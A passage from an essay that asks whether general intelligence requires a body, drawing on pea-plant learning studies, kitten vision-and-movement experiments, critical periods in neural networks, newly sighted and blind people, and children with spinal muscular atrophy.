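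Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, answered that Markel's experiment could not have detected learning. His light did not reliably attract the peas, so they had no dependable response to link with the fan, whereas food always made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Gagliano's team also suspected that light leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood closer together than their own.

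In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Markel (2020) agreed that the weak response made learning harder to detect, but found the perfect response in the original study surprising. Experiments on growth towards light usually expose seedlings to light from one side for three hours or more. In the maze, the light came mostly from above, lasted an hour and followed earlier light from the other side. Mannie Liscum, a plant scientist who specialises in this kind of growth, told *Discover* that he would expect a roughly even split, because seedlings left in the dark grow straight up and then meet the fork.

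Markel's result removes most of the reason to believe that peas can learn by association, since the original evidence depends on a response to light that he could not reproduce. As he says himself, it doesn't prove that they can't. No later replication seems to have settled the matter. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, the entry for the pea study in an online atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt, which it records as failed. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants in response to ultrasound and drought stress stimuli* claims associative learning in tomatoes. It reports that after ultrasound was paired with drought, one stimulus produced the same gene activity as the other. That experiment measured a different response in a different plant, so it can't confirm the pea result.

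### What "plant intelligence" means

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas argued in the early 2000s that plants are intelligent, and in 2006 a group of researchers proposed a field called plant neurobiology. Trewavas defines plant intelligence as growth and development that vary adaptively during an individual's lifetime. By that standard, a plant that grows more roots where the soil is wetter shows some intelligence. In *Plant intelligence dux*, a reply to his critics, he says that plants make choices and decisions. Paco Calvo, a philosopher of cognitive science, also argues that plants have cognition, even though they lack neurons.

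Lincoln Taiz, another plant biologist, is a leading critic. In 2019 he and his colleagues published an opinion article against the idea that plants are conscious. According to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious* (2019), they argued that consciousness requires a complex brain and that plants have nothing resembling one. They also questioned the *Mimosa* and pea studies. Gagliano replied that scientists should not uncritically apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants.

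Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence, because an organism might solve problems without feeling anything. *Debunking a myth*, which takes the critics' side, separates the two and criticizes supporters of plant consciousness for often using the same arguments for both.

Taiz also told Discover that natural selection can easily explain everything about plant behaviour. That does not rule out learning in plants, since natural selection also explains why animals can learn. The flytrap and *Mimosa* both evolved their responses, but *Mimosa*, unlike the flytrap, probably adjusts its response after experience.

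*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* more usefully distinguishes "cognition", which is taking in information and adjusting later responses to it, from "intelligence", which is flexible problem solving when more than one response is possible. By these definitions, plants clearly have cognition, but the evidence for intelligence is much weaker. Habituation reduces one existing response, and nobody has replicated the pea result. Even if the peas did learn, Gagliano and colleagues did not test whether they would respond to a new cue similar to the fan, which would be a first step towards applying old learning to a new problem.

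Whether people call plants intelligent may depend more on what they mean by "intelligence" than on what plants do. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* surveyed researchers and found that 64% of respondents gave the same opinion about every plant behaviour it described. Only two respondents separated the examples meant to show intelligence from those meant to show mere behaviour.

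### Why a body is not enough

No plant comes close to general intelligence, although plants are intelligent if the word means any adaptive response, as perhaps is anything that keeps itself alive. An oak can sense and respond to its surroundings for centuries without learning to solve unfamiliar problems. Plants are therefore good evidence that a body is not enough for general intelligence, however long that body stays in contact with the world.

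A defender of embodiment could reply that plants have the wrong kind of body, because most move slowly and none can walk around an object to see it from behind. This may be true, but a defender who says so accepts that having a body is not enough. The reply is also hard to test by comparing plants with animals, because most animals both move faster and have a nervous system, and either could make the difference.

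Studying plants cannot show whether learning requires a body, because every plant has one. Even conclusive proof that *Mimosa* learns would show only that learning is possible without neurons.

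## Kittens raised without normal vision or movement

Experimenters can control what kittens see and how they move as they grow up. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein showed pairs of kittens the same surroundings, but let one kitten in each pair walk while the other was carried. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight. Psychologists and philosophers often cite this result as evidence that animals must move to learn to see. But most of the carried kittens caught up after two days of walking around in the light, and a later experiment suggests that a kitten can learn to recognise a drop without walking at all.

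### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. They kept the eight pairs in their main group in darkness for the first weeks of life, until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other. They then put each pair in a lit cylinder with striped walls for three hours a day. The active kitten wore a harness at one end of a bar that turned around a central post. The passive kitten rode at the other end in a small box, or gondola. When the active kitten walked or turned, the linkage moved the gondola in the same way, so both kittens had a similar view. The passive kitten could move its head and legs, but could not use its legs to control where it went.

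The tests covered three responses. A normal kitten lowered towards the edge of a table stretches out its paws before it touches anything. It blinks when an object comes quickly towards its face. The third test used the visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a shallow surface on one side and a deep drop on the other. A kitten that can judge depth by sight steps down on the shallow side.

The active kittens passed all three tests. On the cliff, each chose the shallow side in all 12 of its descents. The eight passive kittens in the main group chose it in 50 of 96 descents, about the rate expected by chance. In the other two tests, they did not stretch out their paws or blink.

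Held and Hein then let these eight kittens move freely in a lit room for 48 hours, and they then passed the tests. Retellings often leave out this recovery, so the kittens' delay looks like permanent damage. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, for example, describes the passive kittens' abnormal depth perception but not their recovery.

Darkness alone also delays kittens' response to depth. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that kittens kept in the dark until they were 27 days old at first showed no preference for either side of the visual cliff, and needed about a week of light to match kittens raised normally. The passive kittens in the carousel caught up faster, so they may have learned something useful while riding, but the comparison is loose because they were older.

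The passive kittens in the other two pairs rode for much longer, three hours a day for six weeks (126 hours in total), and still failed. Two kittens are a very small sample, but their failure suggests that the riders needed something other than more time to look around.

### Matching a movement to what it changes

Held had already studied a similar problem in adults. In a 1958 experiment, he and Hein asked people to mark the corners of a square while looking at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. People who moved the hand themselves learned to correct for the shift. People who kept the hand still, or whose hand the experimenter moved, did not. In 1961 Held and a colleague found the same difference between prism wearers who walked around and those who rode in a wheelchair.

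Held's explanation depends on the match between a motor command and the sensory change it causes. In a stable room, a given movement always changes the view in the same way, so an animal that sends the command and sees the change can learn the rule connecting them. It can then tell changes caused by its own movement from those caused by something else moving. Physiologists had proposed in 1950 that the brain keeps a copy of each command for this purpose. Held briefly suggested that the brain also stores past pairs of commands and sensations, giving recent pairs more weight.

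Suppose each step brings the wall 10 centimetres nearer. The active kitten sees the same change after every step, so it can learn the rule and use it in reverse, taking three steps to reach something 30 centimetres away. The passive kitten may push with its legs while the gondola stands still, moves forward 10 centimetres or swings back 5. This kitten sees the same walls, but no rule connects its leg movements to what it sees.

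The passive kitten therefore lacked information as well as freedom, because it saw what its partner saw but didn't receive its partner's motor commands. If it had received both, it would have had the data to work out the rule connecting them, as a machine might from a recording that includes actions. So the carousel shows what happens when a learner's movements have no consistent connection with what it sees, but not that a learner has to choose its own movements.

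### One eye at a time

Riding in a box might have made the kittens fearful or inactive, so that they failed the tests for reasons unrelated to learning. Hein, Held and Gower addressed this possibility in 1970 by training each eye of the same kitten differently. The kitten walked around with one eye open, and at other times rode passively with only the other eye open. It passed the cliff test when it used the eye that had been open during walking, but failed when it used the other. If fear or inactivity had caused the failure, the kitten should have failed with either eye.

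In another of their experiments, kittens that had ridden passively later took the active role. They needed more hours to learn to stretch out a leg towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always been active. Riding had apparently slowed their later learning, perhaps because they had learned to ignore a view that their own movements did not affect.

The deficit is also specific to the movement that the kitten could not watch, so learning to walk by sight evidently does not teach a kitten to reach by sight. Hein and Held (1967) fitted kittens with collars that hid their paws. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, the kittens stretched out their paws normally as a surface approached but could not guide a paw accurately to a target. When Hein, Held and Gower let kittens see their paws with only one eye, the kittens could aim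 their reaches with that eye but not with the other.

Hein later stopped the eyes themselves from moving. *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (Hein, 1980), a progress report to the US Navy, describes five kittens raised in the dark. He cut the nerves to the muscles of one eye, sewed the other eye shut and let the kittens live and walk freely in a lit laboratory. For 12 weeks they bumped into obstacles and could not step accurately across a gap. Then the nerves began to grow back and the eye started to move. A week later the kittens ran through an obstacle course without a collision. Four more kittens, whose eyes never regained movement, still failed after a year.

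Cutting the nerves also widens the pupil and blurs nearby objects, which might have explained the failure. So Hein gave four other kittens eye drops that had the same effects on the pupil and focus but left the eye free to move. They passed within a week. He also immobilised one eye in kittens that had grown up in the light and already guided their movements by sight, and they kept the skill. The kittens needed eye movements to acquire the skill but not to go on using it, which parallels the difference between becoming intelligent and being intelligent.

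A kitten could still learn to use the immobile eye if it walked around with both eyes open, because the movements of the healthy eye were enough. Hein's groups were small and some of his results were preliminary, but they suggest that walking is not sufficient by itself and that other movements matter too. The kittens with an immobile eye walked freely, but this did not help them until the eye could move.

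### Kittens that learned without walking

Several researchers failed to reproduce Held's results, mostly those from his experiments on people. *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space* (Gyr, Willey and Henry, 1979) partly repeated a 1963 experiment by Held and a colleague in which prisms made straight lines look curved, but could not reproduce the advantage of active movement. Other studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that people moved by someone else adapted as well as people who moved themselves, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that active movement helps people adapt to prisms but isn't essential.

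The kitten study was also difficult to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk, who had designed the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, and his colleagues published a different explanation. They suspected that passive kittens paid too little attention to their surroundings because nothing they saw affected them. To test this, they gave some kittens that could not walk something to hold their attention. According to *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020), one group sat still in front of moving toy cars, while each kitten in another group could start a motorised cart by lifting its head against a switch. Both groups learned to recognise the drop on the visual cliff, unlike kittens that had spent similar amounts of time in the light with nothing to hold their attention.

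This is good evidence that kittens can learn to see depth without walking. It doesn't show that they can learn without moving, because the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out. Walk's team noted that the kittens watching the cars moved their heads often. Each movement shifted near objects in the kitten's view more than distant ones, and the kitten produced the shift itself. Given Hein's results with immobile eyes, such small movements may have been enough for the kittens to learn depth. Attention and movement are also hard to separate, since a kitten turns to look at what interests it.

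The cart result is surprising given an experiment on adults that Held and a colleague ran in 1964. People wearing prisms steered their own wheelchairs, so they controlled where they went, as the kittens in the carts did, but they adapted to the prisms only when they walked. The two results don't strictly conflict, because an adult wearing prisms must correct an existing skill, and may have to correct it separately for each kind of movement, while a kitten is learning the skill for the first time.

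### Does movement help learning, or make it possible?

Psychologists who say that perceptual learning depends on movement may mean that movement makes learning faster or better, that learning is impossible without it, or that moving is part of learning itself. James Gibson, whose theory of perception emphasised the information in the changing view, was closest to the first and weakest claim. He thought that active movement could direct attention, but that passive movement should provide enough information. His wife, Eleanor Gibson, thought that an animal had to guide its own movements to discover what a surface allowed it to do. Supporters of the enactive approach, a branch of embodied cognition, make the strongest claim. They hold that perceiving is a skilled activity, so being active is part of learning to perceive, just as swimming is part of learning to swim.

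The carousel experiment alone seemed to support the claim that kittens must walk to learn to guide their movements by sight, but the results from Walk's kittens count against it. Hein's results support the narrower claim that kittens need some eye movement to learn this. Neither result can establish the enactive claim that movement is part of learning. Whether movement is part of learning or only necessary for it, an animal that cannot move will fail to learn, so its failure cannot show which is true.

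A fair test of activity would give two learners the same movements and sensations but let only one of them decide what to do. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried this with 35 pairs of people. Each person wore opaque goggles and held a device whose vibration strength depended on its distance from an object. Both devices sat on one sliding bar, which one person moved while the other rested a hand on their device and let it travel. They had to judge which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider.

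They found no evidence that moving the bar oneself changed performance. This fits the idea that the regular connection between movement and sensation matters more than who chooses the movement. But the participants were adults who already knew how to perceive space, and several said they used tricks that did not involve perceiving width. The same test would be hard to do with kittens, because a kitten in a gondola can't be told to relax and let the machine move it.

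### A closed eye and a striped world

At around the same time as Held and Hein's experiment, other researchers restricted kittens' vision instead of their movement. In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. When they opened it and covered the other, the kittens bumped into table legs and followed the walls with their whiskers. Movshon (1976), in *Reversal of the Behavioural Effects of Monocular Deprivation in the Kitten*, quotes their report that kittens put on a table "walked off into the air". The same kittens jumped down gracefully when the normal eye was uncovered.

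The retina of the closed eye still worked, but few cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, responded to it because the other eye had taken over most of them. Turkel (1974) reports that closing one eye does more damage than closing both. Competition between the eyes explains this otherwise odd finding, since neither eye gains an advantage when both are closed.

The timing of the closure also matters. A sensitive period, often called a critical period, is a stage of development when experience has an especially large and lasting effect. Turkel puts the sensitive period for eye closure in cats at about three weeks to three months of age. Wiesel and Hubel found that kittens with an eye closed throughout this period recovered very little, even after 18 months of seeing with it.

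Movshon tested how quickly that chance of recovery fades. He closed one eye of each of 18 kittens, and at five, six or seven weeks of age he opened it and closed the other. He scored each eye on five simple tests, including the visual cliff and following a moving hand. At first, the kittens were practically blind in the newly opened eye. Those switched at five weeks could use it normally after six days, those switched at six weeks after 24 days, and those switched at seven weeks after nine weeks. Meanwhile, the newly closed eye got worse, fastest in the youngest kittens.

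Movshon's eye-closure kittens lacked much of the brain circuitry for seeing with one eye. They recovered reliable sight in that eye only if it had regained a reasonable share of cells in the cortex, and the chance of this depended strongly on age. Movshon concluded that their recovery was not limited by a need to relearn the match between seeing and moving, as Held's kittens had to. Held's passive carousel kittens could see but had not learned to use what they saw. They recovered in hours or days because their visual systems were presumably intact, and adults can adapt to prisms too.

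Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper asked whether the patterns a kitten sees also matter. In 1970 they reported raising kittens in darkness except for several hours a day in a cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A collar hid the kittens' bodies, so they saw almost nothing but stripes. As young cats, they seemed unable to see lines at right angles to those stripes. Different cells in the visual cortex normally prefer lines at different angles, covering every angle between them, but in these cats Blakemore and Cooper found none that preferred lines at right angles to the stripes.

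Other laboratories disputed the size of the effect. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the cylinder experiment in 1975 with more systematic sampling of the cells and did not find the effect. In 1978 they and two colleagues fitted kittens with goggles that more strictly controlled what reached each eye, and found fewer cells tuned to the missing angle. A kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head, which turns a vertical stripe into a slanting one on the retina, so the goggles were probably a better test. Mitchell (2025), in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods to Let Me See*, recalls that disagreement over these results was "especially jarring".

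Donald Mitchell took up the question because of people with astigmatism, which blurs lines at some angles. Adults who had grown up without glasses for it saw those lines less sharply even when lenses corrected the blur. He and Darwin Muir then found visual deficits in cats that had seen stripes of only one orientation as kittens. Early visual experience therefore affects how well an animal later sees lines at different angles, but the popular claim that a cat raised among vertical stripes is blind to horizontal ones is too strong.

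### How much a kitten can recover

The effects of abnormal vision during a sensitive period can be partly reversed, even when they seem permanent. Mitchell describes a kitten that had one eye closed from 7 to 37 days of age and then spent ten days in complete darkness. When it came out, it could not tell an open trapdoor from a closed one by sight. It could do so the next day, and on the third day it could jump to a striped target. About two months later, both eyes had normal sharpness. Darkness can promote this recovery only at certain ages.

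A small amount of normal experience can also protect a kitten's vision. Mitchell's laboratory gave kittens seven hours of light a day, five with only one eye open and two with both. The two hours with both eyes open were enough for each eye to develop normal sharpness. The effect of visual experience therefore doesn't depend only on its duration, since the five hours with one eye open didn't outweigh the two with both.

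Some links between seeing and moving appear with almost no visual experience. MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, raised kittens in complete darkness until they were six weeks old. Within a day of first seeing light, the kittens followed moving targets and struck at them with a paw. Their ability to see fine detail took three months to develop. Kittens that had one eye closed early in life did not follow or strike at anything when using that eye for a week after it opened.

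This result makes it harder to believe that kittens learn how vision matches movement entirely from scratch. A kitten that can aim a strike after less than a day of sight must have started with much of the necessary structure, or have built it very quickly from what it had learned by moving in the dark. Held's explanation can still be right about obstacle courses and visual cliffs, but a kitten's success or failure after a few hours of experience depends partly on the priors it was born with.

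### Sensitive periods in neural networks

Poor early input can also do lasting harm to artificial neural networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. To imitate a cataract, they blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again. Then they switched to sharp images and gave every network the same amount of further training.

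Networks recovered if the blur ended within roughly the first 40 to 60 passes through the photographs, but never caught up if it lasted longer. The final error rate was about 6% after normal training and more than 18% after training that included 140 passes with blurred images. Turning the images upside down early in training did no lasting harm, perhaps because an inverted photograph still contains the same edges and textures. Training first on random noise did less damage than training first on blurred images. Similarly, closing both of a kitten's eyes did less harm than closing one, although the networks had no second eye competing with the first.

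Achille and colleagues linked the effect to how strongly the output depends on each weight, the adjustable number that sets the strength of a connection. They measured this with the Fisher information, which for a single weight is

F(w) = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w)².

Here x is an image, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to that label. F is large when a small change in the weight w would noticeably change the predictions. F rose quickly early in training and then fell, even though the networks kept improving. Achille and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network first forms its main connections and then can no longer easily rearrange them.

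In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2024), Michael Kleinman, Achille and Soatto then looked for the cause in much simpler networks that can only multiply and add, which makes their learning easier to analyse mathematically. These networks also had sensitive periods, which depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data. Sources of information competed during learning, much as a kitten's eyes do. The same researchers had found in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2023) that networks with two sources of input learned to combine them only if the sources matched properly early in training. Otherwise, the networks could be permanently impaired.

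These networks had no bodies, so sensitive periods do not depend on having one. They can arise in a system that learns in stages, each building on earlier ones. The order of training may therefore matter for a machine, as Bakshi suspects when he objects that robots learn concepts before movement. But the experiments tested only image sorting. And if a network's early training goes wrong, a developer can discard it or return to a saved copy, then train again with better data, which is impossible with a kitten.

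### Walking through a virtual world

Kittens therefore need suitable experience at suitable times, and some of that experience probably has to come from their own movements. But these experiments tested whether a kitten could avoid a drop, place a paw or see a line, not whether it could solve an unfamiliar problem, remember a place or learn from another cat. A kitten that fails the visual cliff has a serious problem with depth, but the failure is only weak evidence about its general intelligence. To argue from the carousel experiment that AGI needs a body, one would have to show that other kinds of thinking depend on visual control of movement, and that nothing else could take its place.

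The carousel experiment is also weak evidence against virtual training in particular. Held's explanation requires a consistent match between movement commands and sensations. A simulator can provide that match because it can shift the view by exactly the right amount when a simulated animal turns its head. By Held's account, a learner in such a world would be like the active kitten.

Experiments with mice come close to testing this. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, raised mice whose visual experience came from virtual reality. The mice ran on a ball in front of a screen. For some, the scene moved as they ran, while for others it moved independently of their running. Mice normally have cells in the visual cortex that respond when the view doesn't change as expected while they run. The mice whose view matched their running developed this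 response. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, the others lacked it until they first saw a scene that moved with their running.

The virtual world was extremely simple. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* notes that the mice could move only forwards and backwards, and that a given amount of running always moved the scene by the same amount. A freely moving mouse also turns and climbs, and it sees near objects shift faster than distant ones. The paper suggests that mice may learn the simple link between running and scene movement too thoroughly, so a brain that develops in a poor simulation may become better adapted to the simulation than to the world outside.

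Froese and Ortiz-Garin raise the same problem with the mouse experiment as with the kitten experiment. The unmatched view removed both control and regularity, so the experiment can't show which the brain needed. The mice also had real legs and muscles, and only what they saw was virtual. Still, a crude artificial scene that changed in step with the mice's movements was enough for one of the brain's checks on the animal's own movement to develop, so for this skill at least, what the animal saw did not have to be real.

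## People who grow up without sight or with little movement

People are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and some grow up without a sense or without most of the movement other children have. Unlike a kitten, a child who has never walked can take a reasoning test, and an adult who has never seen can both take one and explain what they know. As with animals, one success is enough to show that the missing sense or movement isn't essential.

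### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish natural philosopher whose wife was blind, wrote to John Locke about a hypothetical man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which by looking, before he touched them? Molyneux and Locke both thought he could not.

*Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that Molyneux is usually read as asking whether vision and touch share a common spatial structure. The man has had no chance to learn what felt shapes look like, so if he recognised the cube at once, he would have to be relying on something the two senses already had in common.

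To test this, researchers need people who were born blind, whose blindness is curable and who are old enough to follow instructions. Such people are rare in rich countries, where doctors usually treat curable blindness in infancy. Project Prakash finds and treats blind children in India and studies how they learn to see. In 2011 Richard Held, who had built the kitten carousel almost 50 years earlier, and colleagues including Pawan Sinha published a test of five of the project's patients, aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes.

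Within two days of the operation on the first eye, each patient tried to match simple solid shapes from a children's toy set. The patient felt or saw one shape, then picked it out from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time. Patients averaged 98% correct when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. But when they felt the first shape and then looked for it in the pair, they averaged 58%, and none of the five did reliably better than guessing.

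Held and colleagues later retested three of the patients with new shapes, and all three had improved without any training. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* gives their new score as about 80%. Two of the patients were retested five days and a week after the first test, and the third almost five months later. Accounts of the study often say that the children learned within days, which is true of the first two.

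The philosopher John Schwenkler argues in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects* (2012) that the patients in the first test may not have seen the shapes well enough for the test to be fair. They could match one seen shape to another, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains that they might have done so using cruder cues, such as the number of lines. A child who counts lines can match two views of a block without seeing it as a solid object. That child would then fail to match it to a felt block even if vision and touch share a spatial structure.

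Held and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that the patients improved because they quickly learned to see in three dimensions. They thought this unlikely, because newly sighted people take many months to learn to pick out separate objects in a scene. They suggested instead that the patients learned to match simple features that can be both seen and felt, such as corners and curves. Their result shows that, in practice, newly sighted children can't immediately match what they see to what they have felt, but it is weaker evidence about the structure common to sight and touch that interests philosophers.

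The speed of the improvement matters more to the question of embodiment than the first failure. Two children who had been blind all their lives learned to connect sight and touch within a week of ordinary looking and touching. Held and colleagues inferred that the necessary brain connections may already have been in place.

Other parts of vision recover less well. After surgery, the finest detail the five patients could see was between 0.24 and 0.54 degrees across, while normal sight resolves about 0.017 degrees. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* cites several earlier cases in which vision remained far from sharp after late cataract surgery, as expected if human sight has a sensitive period. Yet the patients understood the matching task and did it almost perfectly by touch, so growing up blind had not prevented them from learning to compare shapes.

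### What blind people know about appearance

Aristotle held that nobody can think without mental images. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that people born blind seem to be a counterexample, since they talk like everyone else and show no sign of lacking concepts. Locke doubted that people born blind could understand colour. He imagined a blind man who learns that marigolds are yellow and takes "yellow" to describe how they feel to the touch.

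In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white and grass is green. Adults born blind know that red is similar to orange and different from blue.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested such knowledge in more detail. They gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by the animals' shape, then by skin texture and then by colour. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the two groups' piles agreed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using an index that rises when people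 describe their piles with the same few words.

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though sighted people described colour far more consistently than shape. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. If they did, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

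Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer a good deal about a robin's appearance without hearing it described. This works well for shape but badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

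The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most of them chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said that they have skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

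Agreement on colour may also have been low because people seldom mention the colours of animals, which would have left blind people few descriptions to remember. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this. But Markus Ostarek and two colleagues analysed film subtitles and made a related objection in a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, the colour result shows that useful descriptions of animal colours are scarce, not that blind people make little use of descriptions. The evidence for inference is still good, because it also comes from the pattern of mistakes about shape and texture.

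Blind people know the colours of things better when those things matter more in daily life. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But they did not use colour when they sorted them into groups, so they gave this knowledge less importance.

Blind people also understand what colour can reveal about an object. In a later study from Marina Bedny's laboratory, people heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers, according to The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way*. Because the objects were invented, the participants could not have been repeating memorised facts.

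The gaps are mostly in fine detail. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. Touch seems to fill some gaps. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports an experiment in which people expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for objects they could handle.

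Language and inference can therefore replace much of what sight provides. This raises the question of whether they can do the same for language models, which can also report colours they have never seen. But a blind person who hears that something is round has held round things, so touch has already grounded the word. Locke made this point about a blind person who hears a statue described. Touch does not explain the colour experiments as easily, because nobody can feel a colour.

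### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In type 1, its most common severe form, weakness begins in the first six months of life. Without treatment, children with type 1 never sit unsupported, and most die within two years unless machines help them breathe. Survivors miss nearly all of the crawling, reaching and handling objects that supporters of embodied cognition consider important for early thinking.

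*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11 at a hospital in Milan. The children had taken a standard reasoning test, in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. Because they could not point reliably, an examiner pointed to each option in turn and the child signalled "yes" or "no", for instance with their eyebrows or eyes.

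The children's median IQ on this test was 120, and none scored below the population average of 100. One five-year-old scored 6 out of 64 on a test of movement and 130 on the reasoning test. An eleven-year-old who could not speak scored 4 for movement and 110 for reasoning. Across the group, movement scores and IQ were almost uncorrelated (0.015). Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test, and their median score was typical for their age.

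The median of 120 is probably too high to represent the disease as a whole. The hospital had seen 74 children with type 1, and the 22 in the study were those with stable health, a reliable signal for "yes" and "no", and complete records. The study had no control group, and an examiner who knows the right answer can reveal it by pausing there. The test also covers only one kind of reasoning. The study still shows that some children reason well after moving very little.

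More recent results are less encouraging. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 children aged 18 to 30 months who had received modern drugs for type 1. They could move more than untreated children, but their median cognitive score was 85, compared with 100 for children in general, and 14 scored below 85. Children who were more skilled with their hands tended to have higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), but there was no clear link between cognitive scores and overall strength.

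Biagi and colleagues suggest that handling objects may help children to think, as embodied cognition predicts. Other explanations they give are that the same brain circuits may support both hand skills and thinking, or that a more severe form of the disease may harm both. Some of the cognitive tasks also required reaching or handling objects, so a child with weak hands might fail them for that reason alone.

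The difference between the two studies doesn't mean that treatment lowers intelligence. The toddlers took a test that relied more on their hands, and many of the untreated children who might have scored poorly had presumably died or could not take part. There are also reports of cognitive impairment in individual children with type 1, and there is little research overall. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) found only nine suitable studies covering any type of the disease.

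Hand movements may well make early learning easier, but the untreated children show that reasoning can develop with very few of them. They do not show that it can develop with none, because these children could look around, and 15 of the 22 drove powered wheelchairs with a small joystick or a light-touch switch. Like Walk's kittens in motorised carts, they could change what they saw with a slight movement.

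### Understanding arm movements without arms

Motor simulation theories also give the body a role in understanding other people. On this account, someone who watches another person wave or play the violin imitates the movement in their own motor system and recognises the action through that imitation. The theories became popular after researchers discovered that monkeys have mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches one. If these theories are right, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what other people do with theirs.

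*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments that tested this prediction on people born with missing or severely shortened arms. The participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people, although individual results varied. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that people can understand actions through vision alone.

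Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) later qualified this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, which compared the original five participants and three new ones with 27 people with typical limbs. Everyone watched an actress mime actions such as playing a guitar, in clips that started very short and got longer. The people without typical arms did not need to see more of the mime than the others did to recognise the action.

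The participants then watched films that reduced an actor to 12 dots of light, most of them at the joints. Out of 20 arm actions, the seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10, compared with 14 for the people with typical limbs. On actions that relied on the legs, the seven did as well as the people with typical limbs, with medians of 18 and 17. The eighth participant had neither typical arms nor legs and did worse on both kinds of action. Almost everyone recognised all of the same arm actions in ordinary video.

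Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that silent imitation helps when an action is hard to make out but isn't needed to recognise familiar actions in good conditions. This seems a fair reading of both studies, though the groups were small and not everyone in them lacked hands. One participant had working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders and so had some experience of using them.

Technology Networks' *How People Born Without Hands Reveal Brain Flexibility* describes how many people born without hands use their feet for everyday tasks and tools. Their success shows that a particular limb is unnecessary, but they still grew up acting on the world.

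### The education of Laura Bridgman

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight, her hearing and most of her smell and taste to scarlet fever at age two, leaving touch as the only sense that still worked well. In 1837 Samuel Gridley Howe brought her to his school for the blind in Boston, and he described her progress in the school's annual reports.

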